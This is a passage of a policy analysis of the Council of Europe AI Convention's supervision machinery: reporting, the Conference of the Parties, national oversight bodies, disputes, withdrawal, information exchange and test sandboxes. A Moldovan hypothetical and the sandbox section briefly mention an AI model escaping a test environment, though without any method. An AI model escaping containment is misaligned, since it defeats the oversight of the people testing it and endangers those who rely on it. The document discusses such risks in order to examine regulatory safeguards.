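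How the UK applied the Convention after ratification would affect how many of the ten gaps found by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee it had to close. If the UK applied Chapters II to VI to companies, it would need adequate rules on liability and redress, and Article 16 would support demands for safety evidence before release. Incident reporting, independent verification and protection for whistleblowers would remain optional. The Convention would not require a legal right of access to models, a power to halt their deployment or special safeguards for models whose weights anyone can download. It is unsettled whether the Convention covers models used only inside a company. If the UK chose "other appropriate measures" instead, it would not strictly have to close any of the ten gaps, as long as it addressed the risks in some other way.

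### Flexibility or the status quo

Ministers defend this latitude on practical grounds. Baroness Lloyd argued in June that it suits a country where regulation is mostly organised by sector. A medicines regulator understands hospitals better than a general AI authority would, and the same model can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that governments regulate better when they can identify particular harms. His example was chatbots and suicide, where the government had noticed a possible gap and sought powers to close it. Canada's failed bill also supports the governments' case, because a treaty requiring such a law would have left Canada unable to comply from the day it ratified.

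Critics reply that a treaty this flexible allows governments to ratify it without changing what they already do. Clement-Jones told the Lords that voluntary commitments had "clearly failed" to hold governments or developers to account, and he wanted the UK to champion binding obligations. In *Innovation thrives when rights come first*, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, a civil society group, asked for both prompt ratification and a flexible regulatory framework for AI that applies across sectors, which implies that ratification alone would not be enough.

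The critics have the stronger argument about frontier developers. Regulation by sector works well for a tool that a hospital or a bank uses, but the riskiest decisions about a frontier model come earlier, when the developer decides how to train it, what to test and whether to release it. No British, Canadian or Japanese sector regulator is responsible for those decisions. Nearly all the governments' examples are of harms that appear once a product is in use, and waiting for a harm to appear is a poor plan when its first occurrence could kill many people.

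Ratification would still have some value even if these countries only kept their current measures. At present, British ministers could close the AI Security Institute, and Canada could abandon its code, without breaking any promise to another state. After ratification, each country could still do so, but it would have to put something else in place that addressed the same risks.

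## How compliance is supervised and disputes are settled

A government that ratifies the Convention makes commitments to the other Parties, and Chapter VII gives those Parties most of the responsibility for checking its compliance. They receive its reports and can question and advise it. The Convention has no court of its own, no international body that hears complaints from individuals, and no penalty for a breach.

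### A Party that does little about its developers

Suppose the Convention enters into force on 1 May 2027 and one of the first five Parties is home to a frontier developer. That Party has chosen "other appropriate measures" for private companies and relies on a voluntary code. The developer abandons the code in the summer of 2027, and the government puts nothing in its place. The Party then breaches Article 3(1)(b), because it no longer has any measure that addresses the risks from the developer's activities.

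| Date | Event | Effect on the government |
|---|---|---|
| 1 May 2028 | Deadline for the Conference of the Parties to adopt its rules of procedure | None yet |
| 1 May 2029 | First report due under Article 24 | It must describe what it has done about private companies |
| Late 2029 | The Conference recommends a new measure | It should consider the recommendation but need not follow it |
| Any time | Another Party raises a dispute under Article 29 | It must seek a settlement, by means it agrees to |
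| 10 January 2030 | The government gives notice of withdrawal under Article 35 | The Convention stops binding it on 1 May 2030 |

The other Parties may therefore wait almost two years for an official account of the problem. Article 24 requires further reports "periodically" but sets no interval. The reports must give "details of the activities undertaken", so a government could list its activities without reporting what they achieved. The article does not require the government to publish its reports or let anyone verify them.

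The Conference decides the format of the reports. If the Conference asked each Party to list the frontier developers it hosts and say whether those developers still follow the codes that Party relies on, the answers would expose the breach in this example, whereas a general request to describe national AI policy probably would not. According to the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report, the drafters also "strongly encourage" Parties to invite signatories that have not ratified to describe their measures. The United States could receive an invitation but would be free to decline it.

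If a Party submitted no report, the Conference could do little except ask again. Article 23(8) lets it restrict the participation of a Party that the Council of Europe has expelled for a serious violation of its Statute, as it expelled Russia in 2022. A Party's failure to regulate AI companies is not a ground for restricting its participation.

### What the Conference of the Parties can do

The Conference can identify problems in how Parties apply the treaty, examine the effects of their declarations, recommend interpretations, hold public hearings and propose amendments. It has no fixed timetable. Under Article 23(3), the Secretary General convenes it "whenever necessary", and must do so if the Committee of Ministers or a majority of the Parties asks. According to the commentary, it can meet only on such a request, which is hard to reconcile with the article. On either reading, a single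 Party worried about another Party's developer cannot force a meeting.

Ævarsdóttir would have preferred the treaty to give the Conference an express power to monitor each Party. She concluded that the Conference's powers to identify problems and make specific recommendations were enough to let it review the reports. In her draft opinion, she urged the Conference to examine how every Party complies with Article 3(1)(b), and said she expected peer pressure to produce progress even in states that do not apply Chapters II to VI to companies.

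The Conference's recommendations are not binding, but the drafters describe them as a possible joint opinion of the Parties, which each should take into account in good faith. They could also have some legal effect, because under the general law of treaties a later agreement between the parties about a treaty's meaning counts in interpreting it. If every Party accepted a recommendation that a model is "available for use" once a developer's staff rely on it, a government could no longer easily defend the narrower reading of the research exclusion. The Conference could likewise set out what a voluntary code must achieve to count as an "appropriate measure".

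The governments with the weakest measures would help to write these recommendations. The Conference must also adopt its rules of procedure by consensus, so a single Party could weaken the reporting system at the start by sustaining an objection.

Jan Kleijssen, a former Council of Europe director who had pushed for a stronger text, was more hopeful. In remarks that Ævarsdóttir quotes, he pointed to the committees for the Council's data protection and cybercrime treaties, which had helped make those treaties global benchmarks. The cybercrime committee assesses how Parties apply particular articles and publishes guidance on them. But its members take part for a practical reason, which is that their police need evidence from one another. A government that fails to supervise its AI companies has much less to gain from the other Parties' co-operation.

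### Disputes and withdrawal

Article 29 requires Parties in a dispute to seek a settlement through negotiation or "any other peaceful means of their choice". They can turn to the Conference, which has only a consultative role, or agree to go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice. According to the commentary, the Parties concerned must agree on any procedure, so a government that prefers to keep negotiating can do so indefinitely.

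Some signatories, including Norway, Switzerland, Japan and the United Kingdom, have accepted the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in advance for many disputes with other states that have done the same. If two of them ratified the Convention, one might try to sue the other over it in that court. The respondent would argue that Article 29 leaves both sides to choose how to settle a dispute, and several of these acceptances exclude disputes for which the states have agreed on another method. The suit would probably fail, and it could not be brought against the EU, which cannot be a party before the court, or the United States, which does not accept the court's general jurisdiction.

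Ordinary treaty law offers little more. When one party seriously breaches a treaty, the others can sometimes suspend their own obligations under it. That threat is useful in a trade agreement, but a state that stopped protecting its residents from AI because another state had done so would mainly hurt its own residents.

Withdrawal under Article 35 takes between three and four months, depending on the day of the month the notice arrives. A government need not give a reason or obtain anyone's consent. Türkiye used a similar clause to leave the Istanbul Convention, the Council of Europe's treaty on violence against women. It announced its decision in March 2021, and its withdrawal took effect on 1 July. The European Convention on Human Rights is harder to leave because it requires six months' notice and at least five years as a party. A state that left the AI Convention would keep its duties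 under other human rights treaties.

### National oversight bodies

National bodies would do most of the day-to-day supervision. Article 26 requires each Party to set up or designate at least one "effective" mechanism to oversee compliance with the Convention. These bodies must work "independently and impartially" and have the powers, expertise and resources they need. Because the article is in Chapter VII, it applies even to a Party that has chosen other measures for private companies.

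The Council of Europe's Explanatory Report interprets independence as "a sufficient degree of distance" from the relevant people in the executive and the legislature. The report accepts functional independence, so an oversight unit can sit within a government body that assesses or supervises AI, because legal systems organise independence differently. In the United States, for example, inspectors general audit federal departments from within. Many European data protection authorities are separate institutions, and EU law holds them to a stricter standard of "complete independence".

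The looser standard makes it easier for states to join, and a unit inside a ministry may have better access to information than an outside body. But the unit's independence depends on rules about budgets, appointments and dismissal, which Article 26 does not mention. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general at once, and a federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful. A government that could dismiss its AI overseers this way without consequence would have trouble showing that they worked independently.

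The British AI Security Institute is part of the government's technology department, which also promotes the AI industry. The commentary would permit this arrangement if the institute had enough distance from ministers. The institute's greater weakness under Article 26 is that it cannot compel a developer to co-operate, so the United Kingdom would do better to designate regulators with legal powers and have the institute advise them.

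On what seems the better reading of Article 26, even a state that relies on a voluntary code should give some authority a legal right to information about developers. Article 26(2) refers to the Convention's obligations "as given effect by the Parties", which includes national measures aimed at companies. A body could hardly oversee those measures effectively if it could not find out whether a developer was following them. The point is open to argument, because the Convention's obligations belong to states, and a government could claim that its oversight body needs access only to ministries' files.

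Ævarsdóttir wanted Article 26 to list investigative powers, the power to act on complaints and a duty to report regularly, but the final article contains no such list. The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions criticised the lack of robust, independent oversight, both nationally and at the Council of Europe.

### Two stronger models

The Council of Europe already runs stronger systems of supervision under the European Convention on Human Rights and the Istanbul Convention.

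| | European Convention on Human Rights | Istanbul Convention | AI Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main supervisor** | A court of independent judges | An independent expert group and a committee of the parties | A conference of government representatives |
| **Complaints by individuals** | Yes, after using national remedies | No | No |
| **Country visits** | Possible in a court case | Yes | Not mentioned |
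| **Result** | Binding judgments | Published findings and recommendations | Non-binding recommendations |

Under the European Convention on Human Rights, someone whose government failed to protect her from a company can apply to the Court in Strasbourg within four months of the final national decision. If she wins, the state must comply with the judgment, and the Committee of Ministers supervises compliance. States do not always comply. Türkiye kept the activist Osman Kavala in prison even after the Court ruled in 2022 that the country had failed to carry out an earlier judgment calling for his release.

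The Istanbul Convention is a more realistic comparison, because it also relies on reports and persuasion. Its expert group, GREVIO, has 10 to 15 members who serve as individuals, not as government delegates. They send each state a questionnaire, collect evidence from women's organisations, visit the country and publish their findings. They can also open an urgent inquiry into a serious or persistent pattern of violence. A committee of the state parties issues recommendations based on GREVIO's work.

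A similar group for AI could compare a government's report with what researchers, former employees and foreign regulators knew about the country's developers. It would have no authority over the companies, and the state could ignore its advice. But the government in the example above could not use a list of activities to hide the collapse of its voluntary code, and its voters could read the group's findings.

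Ævarsdóttir proposed an article, borrowed from the Istanbul Convention, under which national parliaments would help review how governments carried out the AI Convention and the Parliamentary Assembly would regularly take stock of progress. The Committee of Ministers adopted the treaty without that article. The Conference could still build part of the Istanbul system itself by inviting evidence from civil society and publishing every report. Article 23(6) lets it propose ways to bring in experts, although the proposal would go to the Committee of Ministers.

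### The indirect route through the European Court

The European Court of Human Rights cannot enforce the AI Convention, although *Western Powers Sign AI Treaty*, a 2024 news item, named it as a possible enforcer. The Court can rule only on the European Convention on Human Rights and its protocols, and the AI Convention gives it no role. The Council of Europe's 1997 biomedicine treaty allows governments to ask the Court for advisory opinions on what that treaty means, but the AI Convention's drafters did not include a similar provision.

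The Court can nevertheless cite the AI Convention when it decides what human rights require. In *Demir and Baykara v. Turkey* (2008), a case about a municipal workers' union, it relied partly on an article of the European Social Charter that Turkey had not accepted. It held that international instruments can show common ground among European states even if the respondent state has not ratified all of them. The Court could therefore rely on the AI Convention in a case against the United Kingdom, a signatory, or even Türkiye, which has not signed it.

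*Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017) shows how such a case might affect companies. A private employer had read an engineer's messages and dismissed him. The Court found that Romania had not adequately protected his private life. It also listed the questions national courts should ask about monitoring at work, such as whether the employer gave notice and could have used a less intrusive method. A similar judgment about a chatbot company could turn the AI Convention's loose duties on risk assessment and information into a list of specific safeguards. The judgment would bind the state, which would have to change the rules for the company.

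This route has several limits. A treaty with one ratification is weak evidence of common ground. In *Marckx v. Belgium* (1979), the Court relied on two treaties that few states had joined, but it stressed that both were in force. A respondent could also cite declarations such as Ukraine's to argue that European states never agreed to apply Chapters II to VI to companies. An applicant must also have suffered harm and spent years in the national courts first, so the route is a poor way to make a developer test its next model.

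It is uncertain whether the Court has cited the AI Convention in any judgment. In December 2025, Stoyanova knew of no judgment on harm from an AI system, so any ruling that used the Convention to define a state's duties over AI developers would have to be very recent.

### Learning about foreign models

Article 25(2), on exchanging information, may be the most useful part of Chapter VII for a state with no frontier developers. It covers risks from companies and from research, including research otherwise outside the Convention, so a Party could not refuse to discuss an incident merely because it happened in a laboratory before a model's release.

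Suppose Moldova has ratified and its hospitals use an American model. Officials hear that a newer version has broken out of a test environment and want to know whether the hospitals' version has the same fault. They could ask the EU, whose AI Office has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about such incidents. The EU would have to share relevant and useful information "as appropriate".

The main obstacle to sharing developers' information with Moldova is confidentiality. The AI Act protects the trade secrets that developers give to the AI Office. It allows the Commission to pass confidential information to foreign regulators only where an arrangement guarantees adequate secrecy, and the Convention has no such rules. Moldova would need a separate arrangement or have to accept a summary. A summary could still be useful, because Moldovan hospitals do not need the developer's code to decide whether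 to disconnect a model from patients' records.

The exchange of information under Article 25 also depends on what the Parties already know, because the article does not require them to obtain information from developers. If the first Parties were the EU and a few small states, nearly all the useful information would come from the EU. If Britain ratified, the Parties would include a government that tests frontier models itself, though it might decline to share results that developers had provided in confidence. The United States and the United Kingdom can already compare technical findings through an international network of AI safety institutes. Most small states do not belong to that network, so the Convention would help them more.

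The Conference could also invite a developer's safety staff to explain an incident, though they would not have to attend. A small state would gain most if the Conference named a contact point in each country and asked for regular summaries of serious incidents, because the state could then learn about dangers it had not known to ask about.

### Supervised test environments

Supervised testing could give governments more information to share. Under Article 13, each Party "is called upon to enable, as appropriate," controlled environments where developers can build and test AI systems under official supervision. This is some of the weakest language in the Convention, so it would be hard to fault a state that offered none.

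Supervised testing usually takes place in a regulatory sandbox, in which a company tries out a product while officials watch and advise. The Council of Europe's Explanatory Report also mentions special guidance and no-action letters, in which a regulator explains when it will not take enforcement action. The report supports these schemes because developers can deal with some risks only at the design stage, regulators learn about a technology before it spreads, and smaller companies get help in complying with the law.

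Frontier developers need help with testing less than start-ups do. They can test models on their own computers, and a small country has few experts or chips to offer them. A testing scheme might attract them if it gave access to something they lacked, such as a hospital system in which to try a medical assistant safely. Officials supervising the test would see how the model behaved and could warn other Parties about any problems through the information exchange in Article 25. Supervision would not by itself make a test safe, because officials who did not understand how an agent might escape could approve an environment that failed to contain it.

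### Preparing the first Conference

Until the Convention enters into force, its "custodian" is a committee of government experts called CDNET. The Council of Europe's *Terms of reference of the Steering Committee* (2025) gives CDNET this role for 2026 and 2027 and instructs it to promote signatures and ratifications. Seven of the committee's 11 planned products concern HUDERIA, the non-binding method for assessing AI risks. None of the 11 is a draft of the Conference's rules or a format for national reports.

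CDNET first met in April 2026 and elected Mario Hernández Ramos, a Spanish law professor, as chair. Moldova, Canada and Israel described efforts to speed up ratification, according to the Council of Europe's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026), which records no discussion of how the Conference would work. Even if all three ratified, the Convention would still need ratification by two more member states. At its second meeting, in October, the committee adopted HUDERIA guidance on consulting stakeholders and on dividing responsibilities in AI projects. The Council of Europe's news up to 24 November gave no date for a first Conference.

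Preparations may still be under way. Council of Europe staff can adapt the rules of other treaty committees, and the Convention allows a year for adopting them. But the first reports are due a year after that deadline. If the Parties spent the whole first year arguing about procedure, governments would have little time to collect information from developers in the agreed format.

There is also no sign of an amendment or protocol. Any Party, the Conference or the Committee of Ministers can propose an amendment, but the Committee must approve it before the Parties vote on it. Canada and Japan would have no vote in the Committee, though each could block the amendment afterwards by not accepting it.

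A protocol is the more likely way to add duties for frontier developers, such as compulsory incident reports. The Cybercrime Convention has two protocols. The United States signed the one on electronic evidence but not the one on racist material online, because that one conflicted with its protection of free speech. It could likewise stay out of a protocol on frontier models.

### The agreement with Microsoft

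In October 2026 the Council of Europe signed a co-operation agreement directly with Microsoft in Strasbourg (Daws, 2026, *Council of Europe and Microsoft sign AI cooperation agreement*). The Council of Europe's announcement (2026) describes a framework for co-operation to promote human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

The Council of Europe made a similar arrangement in 2017, when it exchanged letters on co-operation with technology companies including Microsoft, Google, Facebook and Apple. The new agreement could help if Microsoft tried HUDERIA on its products or explained its safety testing to governments, but it does not relieve any state of its duty to address the risks the company creates. A government could cite Microsoft's co-operation in its report under Article 24, but it would still have to show what the company had changed as a result.
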